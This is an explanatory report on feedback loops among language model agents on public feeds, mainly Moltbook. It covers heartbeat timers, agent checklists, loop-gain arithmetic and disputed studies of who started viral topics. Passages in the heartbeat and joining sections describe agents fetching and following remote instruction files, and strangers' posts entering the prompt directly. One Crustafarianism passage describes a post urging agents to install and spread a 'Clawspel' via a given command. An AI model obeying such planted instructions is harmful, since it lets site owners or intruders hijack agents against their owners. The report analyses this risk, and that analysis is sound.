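# Feedback loops among language model agents in shared public feeds

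## How one agent's post becomes another agent's prompt

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reads input from its environment and chooses actions, such as posting, replying or voting, without a person approving each one. In 2026 such agents became regular users of public websites. Some post among people on general platforms such as X and Reddit. Others post on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 and lets people watch but not post. In both settings, one agent's output becomes input for other agents, and their output can return to the first agent as input, forming a feedback loop.

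Most feedback of this kind is harmless, and without it agents in a forum would post but never respond to each other. But it can cause two problems. A topic can run away, meaning that it keeps gaining attention because it already has attention, beyond what the agents would give it if each judged alone. Accounts can also start boosting the same posts or repeating the same claims, in a way that looks like collusion even when nobody arranged it. How likely either problem is depends a good deal on ordinary technical details, so it helps to follow one agent through a single visit.

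### One visit to the feed

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant program. A timer called the heartbeat starts each visit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for users who log in through the AI company Anthropic, and runs day and night unless the owner sets active hours. Each time, the program sends the model a standing prompt telling it to read the file HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and return a short code if nothing needs attention.

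The owner can put anything in that file. An agent that joins Moltbook adds an entry about the site. Willison (2026) reproduced this entry in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It instructs the agent to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follow it if four hours or more have passed since the last visit. Willison pointed out that a dishonest owner of the site, or an intruder, could send new instructions to every agent that checks in.

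Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each about every 20 minutes. They published the checklist that all thirteen followed on each visit. The agent first looks at its notifications and answers any comments on its own posts. Then it fetches the 25 newest posts and finds three that interest it. It comments, upvotes whatever it finds interesting, and follows any agent it has upvoted several times. If it has something to say, it writes its own post. Last, it saves the time of the visit to a memory file.

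The checklist requires every step in every session, so the operators decided that these agents would comment, while the model determined where they commented and what they wrote.

The fetched posts enter the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. In the study, the window held 200,000 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Claude models. It also contains the owner's instructions, the agent's personality file and the history of earlier sessions, which OpenClaw summarizes when space runs out. The model receives all of this as one long text and produces a continuation, with no separate channel for the posts it reads. A stranger's post is therefore literally part of the prompt, even if the model has learned to give it less weight than the owner's instructions.

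When the model produces a comment, OpenClaw sends it to Moltbook, which may require the agent to solve a garbled arithmetic problem within five minutes before the comment goes public. The platform then decides which posts each account sees. The feed is the ordered list of posts it shows an account. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how Moltbook can order posts by Hot, New or Top, and how moderators can pin them.

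Simulated platforms have explicit rules for sorting posts. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), an agent's candidate posts are its own, those of accounts it follows, and a random 30 per cent of the rest. The program ranks them by recency and engagement and keeps the top ten, each with up to ten recent replies. It then drops the lowest-scoring entries until the feed fits into the context window. The agent can't scroll further as a person could, so it doesn't see the posts that were cut.

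### Four routes back

An agent's post can return to it, or reach its neighbours, by four routes. In a reply loop, replies draw further replies. For example, agent A asks how to back up its files, agent B suggests a method, and A answers B after checking its notifications at the next heartbeat. In an imitation loop, agents see posts and write new ones on the same theme. For example, an agent fetches 25 posts, finds that six are about machine consciousness, and writes a seventh. Both routes start with the feed more often than with a direct approach. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between autonomous agents on Moltbook began when one agent discovered another's new post.

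A ranking loop forms when a feed sorts posts by votes, shares or replies, because these make a post more visible and a more visible post gets more of them. A post with ten comments climbs the Hot list, where more agents see it and some add comments. The simulation in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) includes this loop, since every comment also adds a like to the post above it. A post's score is the base-10 logarithm of its net likes plus a term for how recent it is. On its own, such a rule would show every agent the same top post.

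The designers therefore add a large random amount to each post's score, drawn separately for each agent. Under their formula, a post with ten times the net likes of another post of the same age ranks above it in only about 55 per cent of feeds. This weakens the ranking loop but does not remove it, and a real platform might not choose to add so much randomness.

The memory loop is slower. An agent saves an idea it has read and repeats it in later sessions. For example, it might read a tip about a software tool, write the tip into its memory file, and recommend the tool in a different community the following week. By then the original post may no longer appear in any feed.

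### Loop gain

How far a feedback loop spreads depends mainly on its gain, the average number of further agent posts that one post causes. Activity grows when the gain is above one and dies out when it is below one, because each generation of posts is then smaller on average than the last. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the same quantity, called the branching factor, to study retweets.

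Some invented numbers show how it works. Fifty agents see a post, and each replies with probability 0.01, so the post draws 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 replies on average. If fifty agents also see each reply, and respond at the same rate, the next generation averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 posts, the one after that 0.125, and so on. Counting the original post, the thread comes to

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 posts.

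With 90 viewers, the gain is 0.9 and the total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. With 95 viewers, the gain is 0.95 and the total is 20. Adding viewers has little effect when the gain is low but a large effect when it is close to one. At that point, a small change to a sorting rule could double the length of the average thread, even if no one intended it.

At 100 viewers the gain reaches one and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Above 100, a thread may still die out but is no longer certain to. With 120 viewers, and a gain of 1.2, about 68 per cent of threads would die out by chance, mostly within their first few replies. The rest would grow until they reached a limit that the formula leaves out, such as a rate limit or a shortage of agents that had not yet replied.

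The example assumes that replies are as visible as posts, but on real platforms they usually aren't. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, counted replies on Moltbook in its first week. In threads with at least one comment, the original post drew 5.57 direct replies on average, while a comment on it drew 0.153. Using the first figure as the gain would predict an endless thread. The checklist of Wilson and colleagues suggests one reason for the gap. An agent on that routine reads 25 posts and picks three, so if it comments on all three, a post in its feed has a 12 per cent chance of a comment, and nine such readers would push the gain above one. But the agent fetches posts, not comments, and under the checklist only the author of the post above a new comment is alerted to it.

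Models of human discussion often assume a milder decline. In *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), each of N people replies with probability 1/(N + r), where r is the depth in the thread. The original post therefore gets one reply on average, each reply below it gets slightly less than one, and every thread eventually ends. Simulated threads are typically about three posts deep, in line with data from social media.

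A reply carries a record of the post it answers, but a post that imitates another has no record of its source, and neither does an idea that resurfaces from a memory file. If researchers compute the gain from replies alone, they leave out two of the four routes, so the result is better read as a minimum.

### Why agents may behave differently from people

The arithmetic is the same for people and programs, but the inputs may differ, partly because many agents are near-copies of one another. Of the thirteen agents in the study by Wilson and colleagues, nine ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, nine kept OpenClaw's default personality file, and five did both. The researchers set them up this way to allow comparisons, but owners who never change the default settings would also end up with near-identical agents.

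Copies of one model tend to react alike to the same text, so replies may arrive all together or not at all. An average gain of 0.5 could then hide a few topics with a gain far above one among many that interest no agent. But copies behave less alike when they are configured differently. When Wilson and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the personality file, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words.

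Agents also reply quickly and at any hour. Half of the Moltbook posts that got any comments got their first within 24 seconds, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Eziz found that when a comment drew a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds. A large group of agents can respond this quickly even if each one checks in only every few hours. Moltbook had about 25,000 agents after a week, and if each woke once every four hours, at staggered times, nearly two would wake every second. Some operators probably also run their agents continuously. Speed does not in itself raise the gain, and a thread with a gain of 0.5 still dies out, within seconds if its replies come that fast. But speed gives moderators less time to notice a thread with a gain above one.

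Agreeableness strengthens the imitation and ranking loops, because an agent that agrees with what it reads is more likely to upvote it or write more of the same. Language models tend towards sycophancy, favouring answers that match a user's stated opinion even at the expense of accuracy. They also conform to the answers of other models, to a degree that varies with the set-up. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence and adds new evidence on herding around popularity counts. Owners can also change how agreeable their agents are. One of Wilson and colleagues' agents, with a personality file that called for debate, used about one phrase of disagreement for every three sentences, three times the rate of the default agent.

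### Similar posts without feedback

Similar posts are weak evidence of feedback because the agents have so much in common. If a hundred agents all write about waking up without memories in the same week, they may have read one another's posts, or they may have started from the same instructions. OpenClaw's default personality file contains the line "Each session, you wake up fresh", and a hundred copies of a model with that line in the context window might well write such posts even if they couldn't read anything on the site. A big news story could also lead agents to write similar posts independently.

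Rizoiu and colleagues' tutorial calls events that come from outside "immigrants" and events set off by earlier events "offspring". A burst of posts can consist of either, and the two kinds of burst look the same unless examined closely.

To measure how much agents influence one another, researchers need an independent baseline of the choices the same agents make when they cannot see one another. They run the same models with the same prompts, hide the feed, and count how often a given topic still turns up. Only the excess over that count can be attributed to influence. Hashemi and colleagues point out that influence alone is not a feedback loop. In a loop, the agents' own choices make up the signal that later agents see. If an experimenter invents a majority opinion and an agent goes along with it, the result shows influence but not feedback. A simulation can provide both the baseline and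 a feed made up of the agents' own choices. On a live platform, nobody can rerun the week with the feed switched off, so studies of real sites have to use substitutes for the baseline, which makes their causal claims weaker.

Researchers have had a similar argument about much simpler programs, the bots that edit Wikipedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) found that these bots undid one another's work, in some cases for years. Between 2001 and 2010, bots on the English edition reversed other bots' edits 105 times each on average, compared with 3 for human editors. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) reexamined the edits in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and disagreed. They found that about 94 per cent of these reversals never drew one in return, and most were routine upkeep of links. When people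 renamed an article and later changed the name back, bots updated the links each time, which made the bots appear to be fighting. They also found a few real loops. In July 2016, a bug in one bot caused it and another bot to reverse each other 41 times on a single page in four days, until Wikipedia editors complained and the developer switched the faulty bot off.

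## Moltbook: many comments, few conversations

Moltbook is the obvious live site on which to look for feedback loops, because nearly every account is supposed to belong to an agent. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, agents published 44 posts that day and about 7,400 two days later, when the site became widely known. By 2 February, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. Meta bought it on 10 March, during the 78 days that *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers.

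Registrations are a poor guide to activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until 6 October and found that 184,909 agents had ever posted or commented. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around launch and then fell by more than 90%, while registrations kept rising, reaching about 2.9 million in June. In early October, agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily. Most of the research covers the first six weeks, which were probably the least typical.

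### How an agent joins

The owner of an OpenClaw agent adds Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions for the agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill file also contains an instruction to add the heartbeat entry that Willison reproduced, which sends the agent back to the site for a checklist. On 5 February, Moltbook cut the interval between these visits from four hours to 30 minutes.

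Agents get no reward for taking part, but they follow instructions that urge them to "be the friend who shows up". An agent may therefore have commented on Moltbook only because its checklist had a step for commenting. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts.

A shared timer could also make agents act at the same time, so that many of them would read each post at once. Eziz looked for a common four-hour rhythm in the first week and found almost none. The value was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (actions spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all actions at the same point in the cycle).

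### Why threads stop after one layer

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days up to 9 March. About 40 per cent of the posts drew a comment, and the median wait for the first one was 55 seconds. In 85.6 per cent of the threads with comments, every comment replied to the post rather than to another comment. In 91.4 per cent, the agent that wrote the post never commented. The paper's summary reports this as 91.4 per cent of authors never returning to their threads, but the researchers counted threads, so an agent with fifty threads is counted fifty times.

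Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the short waits as a sign of automatic responders that don't take in the post. Speed alone is weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, a language model can read a post and write a comment within seconds. The busiest accounts provide stronger evidence. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 12 milliseconds, too short for a model to read anything. The researchers also found 58,747 cases in which one agent left five or more comments under another agent's post.

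For the reply loop, the number that matters is how many replies a comment draws. Eziz's figure for the first week was 0.153. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* has a lower one, 0.07, for the first three and a half days, when the average post drew 7.70 direct replies. If each layer of comments draws replies at that rate, a post ends up with

7.70 + 7.70 × 0.07 + 7.70 × 0.07² + … = 7.70 / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 8.3 comments.

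Replies below the first layer add about 0.6 of a comment. Even with Eziz's higher figure, a comment leads to only 0.18 further comments in total. Comments would have to draw roughly 6 to 14 times as many replies for threads to sustain themselves.

Eziz considers two possible limits on thread length, the chance that a comment gets any reply and the time a reply takes, and concludes that the first is what keeps threads short. Faster agents would therefore not make threads longer, but agents that returned to old threads might. The data can't show whether agents ignore comments or the feed hides comments from them, because both would produce the same pattern.

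Another possible reason is that agents give each other little to argue about. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates to label pairs of messages. About a third of the replies supported the message they answered, almost two thirds had no argumentative connection to it, and 0.01 per cent conflicted with it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, used a language model as the judge and found more hostility, in 3.6 per cent of comments under ordinary posts and 13.7 per cent under hostile ones. Both studies put disagreement low, but their results differ too much to establish its true level. Hostility may be more common under hostile posts because it spreads, or just because some subjects provoke every agent that reads about them.

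Loops could still exist in particular places even with an average gain this low. The deepest thread that Zerhoudi and colleagues found had 47 levels of comments. If every comment had a 15 per cent chance of a reply, a chain that long would almost never occur, so the gain must have been close to one somewhere. Two agents that each answer every notification could produce such a thread. They could continue until a rate limit or an owner stopped them, but they would add one comment at a time and wouldn't necessarily draw in anyone else.

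The largest threads are harder to judge. Posts with at least 100 comments make up 0.49 per cent of all posts in De Marzo and colleagues' data, yet they hold about 62 per cent of the comments. The researchers exclude them when they study the shape of threads, because their copies may be incomplete. A runaway reply loop would be among these threads, but much of their content is spam. A filter for repeated texts and for threads with few distinct authors caught 33,578 posts that held about 10 million comments, half of all those stored. Many of these posts had suspiciously round comment totals, such as 505 or 1,005, which the researchers attribute to rate limits. A script can post a thousand copies of a message without getting any replies, so these threads can grow large without feedback.

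In theory, when the gain is exactly one, both the depth and the width of a thread grow with the square root of its size, so a thread with four times the comments should be twice as deep. In threads of 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grew only as the 0.1 power of size, which makes a thread with four times the comments about 1.15 times as deep. Nearly all of the growth was in width, from agents replying to the original post.

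### How often agents answer each other

Reciprocity, the share of interactions that the other party returns, is another way to look for reply loops. Published values for Moltbook range from 1 to almost 20 per cent, with the lowest in *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). Most of the variation probably comes from differences in what each group counted and when.

| Study | Period in 2026 | What counts as a link | Share returned |
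|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 27–31 January | A reply to another agent's post or comment | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | A comment directly on another agent's post | 1.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | A comment to another agent | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | An interaction with another agent | 3.3% |

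Price and colleagues count a comment as returned only if the author who received it comments on one of the commenter's own posts. Their 1 per cent figure therefore leaves out the most natural way of replying, which is to answer the comment in the same thread. The 19.7 per cent figure includes such answers, but it comes from a few days when only about 6,000 agents were active, so the same agents could more easily meet again.

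Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3 per cent with 22 per cent on Twitter and 30 to 60 per cent on Reddit, but the Twitter figure measures mutual follows rather than replies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit, and also finds far more returned and chained exchanges on Reddit. Eziz applied the same measures to both sites and found deeper threads on Reddit too. The evidence that Moltbook has less back-and-forth looks solid, but the size of the difference is less certain.

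The agents returned 19.7 per cent of links, which is low by human standards but well above chance. They had made only about 0.2 per cent of all possible links, so if they had picked partners at random, they would have returned about 0.2 per cent of links as well. A few agents that replied to almost everybody must account for some of this hundredfold difference, but probably not all of it.

### Votes and visibility

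The ranking loop might be strong even if reply loops are weak, since an agent can push a post up the feed without talking to its author. Price and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of Moltbook accounts received 97.0 per cent of the upvotes in the first twelve days. When they sorted accounts by date of first post, the earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the latest quarter 1.9. A ranking loop would produce this pattern, but Price and colleagues point out that latecomers also had fewer days to collect votes, and that the first accounts may have had more skilled owners or help from the platform.

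The vote counts are also suspect. One early post had 886,840 upvotes, yet the most popular post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover the same twelve days and another month, had 7,858. Their 1.3 million posts had 3.2 million upvotes in total, while the averages of Price and colleagues imply roughly 4.4 million for just 20,040 posts. Either the site later removed many early votes or Zerhoudi and colleagues missed the posts that had them. In their data, the top 1 per cent of agents received 43.5 per cent of the upvotes. This is still very unequal, but the more extreme figure is probably due in large part to a few odd posts.

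Zerhoudi and colleagues see a ranking loop in their data. A post's length had almost no relation to its upvotes (a correlation of 0.06), while its number of comments had a moderate one (0.32). They may be right, but posts that agents like would attract both comments and upvotes even if the feed didn't promote them, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments on Reddit, but only as that number to the power 0.79 on Moltbook. A Moltbook post with ten times the comments therefore has only about six times the upvotes. Where the feed ranks posts by score, a large discussion gains less visibility from its size than it would on Reddit, which should weaken the feedback loop.

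The researchers tested four explanations for the lower exponent: hidden downvotes, votes that stop arriving before comments do, the author's standing, and contentious subjects. None accounted for it, and the exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every subset of the data. The checklist is also an unlikely explanation, even though for weeks it included a step for commenting but none for upvoting. A general reluctance to vote would lower every post's total by the same proportion and leave the exponent at one. The pattern also lasted for months after the checklist began to include upvoting.

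A ranking loop could also apply to accounts, if agents that receive attention today receive more tomorrow. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this in daily networks of who commented on whom. They ranked agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents who themselves receive attention. After the first few days, the top agents' share of the total dropped and stayed low. No more than nine agents stood out on any day, and they changed from one day to the next. So any advantage a popular post has doesn't seem to bring its author lasting prominence.

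### Copies and drift

Imitation is harder to trace than replies or votes, but exact copies are easy to count. They made up 34.1 per cent of messages in the first three and a half days, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*. The seven most common texts appeared 9,639 times in total, and several advertised cryptocurrencies. Among the messages that were not exact copies, only 0.2 per cent of pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. This looks more like scripts pasting text than agents picking up a theme, because a model that imitates a post normally rewords it. Agents may still have imitated each other more loosely, since two posts about machine consciousness can have few words in common.

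The largest recorded burst of posts also consisted of copying. A token scheme called mbc-20 let agents "mint" tokens by posting a fixed line of code. On 9 February they published 356,389 such posts, 96 per cent of everything Feng and colleagues recorded that day. (Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 148,897 posts a day, on 11 February, so at least one of the collections has large gaps.) The agents had a reason to mint that didn't depend on reading anyone else's posts, and people may well have told them to do it, even though the minting posts look like a runaway topic.

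Hardly anyone discussed the flood of minting posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts about it in communities unrelated to tokens, 305 of them complaints, against some 597,000 minting posts over the month, or about one for every 670. The true number of reactions must be higher because the count excludes token communities and comments, but a gain above one seems impossible.

Li and colleagues ran the most careful test for imitation. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how similar two posts are. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they took the 20 posts that the agent had written before the comment and the 20 it wrote afterwards, and calculated

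change = (average similarity of the 20 later posts to the target) − (average similarity of the 20 earlier posts to the target).

The change centred on zero, whereas it would tend to be positive if agents took up the themes of posts they had commented on. It looked much the same when the researchers replaced each of those posts with a random post from the same day. Agents' posts also did not become more like the site's average post over time.

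The test can miss some kinds of imitation. It covers only agents with at least 40 posts, whereas the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. One imitation among 20 posts would hardly change the average. The random post from the same day may also have been in the agent's feed, in which case the comparison would cancel out imitation of the feed as a whole. The result is good evidence that commenting on a post doesn't shift an agent's own posts toward its theme for weeks, but it doesn't rule out brief imitation, such as an agent reading six posts about consciousness and writing one itself before changing the subject.

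### Do upvotes change what agents write?

Feng and colleagues appear to contradict Li and colleagues on this question. Feng's team treated each agent's most upvoted post as a reward and compared the agent's posts before and after it. Among agents with high karma (the site's running total of approval), about 60 per cent of posts came after the reward, which the team interpreted as a sign that upvotes encourage posting. In a second test, on 9,214 agents, 71 per cent wrote posts that were less like their profile description after the reward than before. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

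Neither result has a baseline that isolates the effect of the votes. Among agents with less karma, the share of posts after the reward fell to about 35 per cent. By the same reasoning, this would suggest that upvotes discourage them. If votes were easier to get in the site's first days, many agents would also have their best post early and most of their output after it, regardless of how the votes affected them. Feng and colleagues themselves found that agents drift away from their profiles within a week of arriving, whether or not they are rewarded. An agent that took up minting in February would show the same fall.

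Li and colleagues had a better control. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the first group and away from the second. When they repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random, the result was practically the same. The two findings can both be true, since an agent can abandon its profile without moving towards whatever earned it votes. But only movement towards what earned votes would close a feedback loop, and there is little sign of it.

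### Human-like totals without human-like conversation

De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless argue that Moltbook as a whole behaves much like a human site. Their data cover eight months, 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The distribution of comments has a heavy tail, as on Reddit, with most posts getting few or none and a small number getting an enormous share. The fraction by which a post's comment count grows in each half hour falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier researchers found on Twitter. With the fitted exponent of 1.23, this growth rate is about one seventeenth as high for a ten-hour-old post as for a one-hour-old post. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve.

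This finding need not conflict with *Form Without Function*, because the two papers mostly measure different things. A heavy tail describes how many comments each post gets, and reciprocity describes who answers whom. If thousands of agents comment on whatever is at the top of the feed and never come back, the distribution of comments can look human even though the agents rarely answer each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found both patterns in a single dataset and warned that heavy tails and short paths between accounts also arise in non-social systems.

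Where the two papers measure the same thing, their choice of threads explains much of the gap. De Marzo and colleagues report that 13.2 per cent of threads are completely flat, against 85.6 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. The lower figure covers only threads with at least 25 comments, while the higher one covers every thread with at least one comment, and a thread with one comment is always flat. Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection method also missed some nested comments. De Marzo and colleagues also report that thread depths clustered around one typical value at launch and two typical values later, so some of the early findings may no longer hold.

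De Marzo and colleagues attribute Moltbook's rare long-lived posts to "self-reinforcing engagement cascades", a form of feedback. Their data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if some posts were more interesting to language models, or if owners promoted them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) offers better evidence for feedback, from another site. It examines thousands of agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. The wiki's records preserve what each agent could see before it wrote. A simple rule in which agents copy what they see was enough to reproduce the heavy-tailed distribution of the number of agents that met on each page. Copying can therefore produce such a pattern among agents, but whether it did so on Moltbook is still open, because no comparable record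 exists of what each agent there had in its feed.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely. If the distribution of connections in a network has a heavy enough tail, even a weakly contagious idea can persist, because it keeps reaching a few very well-connected accounts. This result comes from an epidemic model, which assumes that those who catch something pass it on. It isn't clear that this assumption holds on Moltbook, where most comments get no reply. Li and colleagues also found that what agents wrote next showed no trace of the posts they had commented on.

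## Moltbook: who started the topics that spread

A few topics made Moltbook famous in its first week. Agents announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crabs and shedding shells. Others asked whether they were conscious, published manifestos calling humanity obsolete, or proposed a secret language for agents. Screenshots spread quickly on X. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". Many people assumed that agents had come up with these topics themselves and picked them up from one another, which would make them runaway topics.

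Ning Li tested that assumption in *The Moltbook Illusion* and concluded that people had started most of the topics. The first version is dated 7 February, and a revision dated 12 February adds five days of data. The conclusion may well be right, but the two versions conflict on important points, and much of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Timing as a sign of human prompting

The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes only on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. To measure how uneven an agent's posting is, Li used the coefficient of variation:

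coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent has gaps of 0.1, 9, 0.5 and 2.4 hours. Its mean gap is 3 hours and its standard deviation is about 3.6 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.2. Li treated authors below 0.5 as autonomous and authors above 1.0 as human-influenced.

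The first version classifies 7,807 authors with at least three posts. Of these, 26.5 per cent were regular, 36.8 per cent were irregular and the rest were unclear. The revised version requires five posts and classifies 9,838 authors, of whom 15.3 per cent were regular and 54.8 per cent irregular. Most authors had posted too rarely to classify (65 per cent in the first version and 82 per cent in the second), so neither version covers the typical account. Price and colleagues found that the median account was visibly active for 2.48 minutes.

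Three posts also give only two gaps to judge by, so an author who posts at random times would be classed as regular 35 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the formula for the standard deviation.

An agent that visits on a perfectly regular timer can still post at irregular intervals, because it can skip posting on some visits. If it posts on each visit with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits.

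Li also assumed that agents woke every four hours or more, but Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five days would have a coefficient of about 1.2, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced even if its owner never intervened. Few agents post on every visit, but the change may help explain why so many more authors were irregular in the revised version, whose data run to 10 February.

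*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists more ordinary causes of irregular timing: a mention that wakes the agent early, a rate limit, a laptop that shuts down, or an owner who runs out of tokens. Wilson and colleagues restarted some of their own agents' sessions by hand after server trouble or rate limits, occasionally at a different frequency, although the agents' checklist stayed the same.

Zerhoudi and colleagues came close to a replication. They calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents still on the site in March and found 99 of them irregular, although these accounts were obviously automated, with median gaps below four minutes and often below one. The comparison isn't exact, because they counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold at 0.7. Li's revised version excludes comments because agents may write them at any time in reaction to others. Still, an account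 can clearly have irregular timing without a person operating it.

Lewis says that regular timing can settle whether posting is automated, while irregular timing is only evidence. That seems fair, but regular timing doesn't settle who chose the subject, since an owner can write a subject into the agent's files and let it post on schedule.

The first version of Li's paper included supporting evidence. Authors who posted irregularly were more likely to have owners with no followers on X (28.5 per cent of the most irregular group, against 18.3 per cent of the most regular), and their posts showed more signs of promotion. In the revised version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content of the posts was significantly associated with timing. Li now describes the signals as independent of each other and bases the case mainly on a shutdown of the site.

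### Six topics and their first authors

For each of six topics, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, then examined the timing of its author's posts. The table also gives the revised version's figures for how much each topic's share of posts fell after the shutdown.

| Topic | First author's timing | Drop in share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
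| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 7.2-fold | Started by people |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li stresses that no topic began with a regular author, but only four of the first authors had posted enough to classify. Regular authors were also rare, making up 9.2 per cent of the authors active between 30 January and 2 February. Four authors picked at random from that group would include no regular author 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴), so the result is about what one would expect if timing had nothing to do with starting a topic.

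The consciousness topic is a good test of the method. Li traces it to a post published on 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and thinks a person probably wrote it carefully. The description matches a post by Dominus, an agent that Lewis studied. That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too fast for a person to have typed it. So the irregular account that started the topic was probably running automatically, at least when it commented.

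Dominus's owner may still have suggested the subject, but Dominus could have chosen it without being prompted. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the line "You're becoming someone", and Moltbook's skill file included a suggestion to start a discussion about life as an agent.

The phrase "my human" comes even more plainly from the skill file, which encouraged agents to share something they had helped "your human" with. Posts that matched the file's suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts. Ranking by votes could therefore have spread the platform's own suggestions further, regardless of who ran the agents.

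Crustafarianism looks more like a campaign. Its founding post, on 29 January, said that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li takes the joke as a sign of a human author. This isn't strong evidence, because language models can write such jokes too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) has a better argument, which is that one agent wrote most of the posts about the religion. One of that agent's posts urged other agents to spread the "Clawspel" on Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks, and gave a command for installing it. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation instructions.

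*The Moltbook Files* (2026) nevertheless lists religious talk, with words such as "sacred", "church" and "covenant", among the site's 16 most prominent topics. That category is probably much wider than Crustafarianism, because Li's keywords for the religion matched only 0.51 per cent of posts before the shutdown and 0.18 per cent afterwards.

### The shutdown

Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to the public. It then reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used the outage as a natural experiment. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li's interpretation is that owners who were actively steering their agents noticed the outage first and reconnected sooner.

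The shutdown itself makes some authors look irregular. An agent with 30 gaps of exactly four hours between posts, and one of 44 hours because the site was closed, has a mean gap of 5.3 hours and a standard deviation of 7.1, so its coefficient of variation is 1.3. Only authors who posted both before and after the shutdown have a gap like this. The early returners probably included many of them, so a high share of early returners would be expected to look irregular. Li's revised description of the calculation mentions removing gaps of less than one second, but not the shutdown gap.

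A second result fits this explanation. When Li looked only at posts from 3 to 6 February, after the restart, the regular share jumped to 47.9 per cent, though short periods can also make authors look more regular than they are. In the revised version, Li attributes the jump to heartbeat agents that resumed before people did, without needing to be reconnected. This is hard to reconcile with the findings elsewhere in that version that human-influenced agents returned first and that every agent needed a new key.

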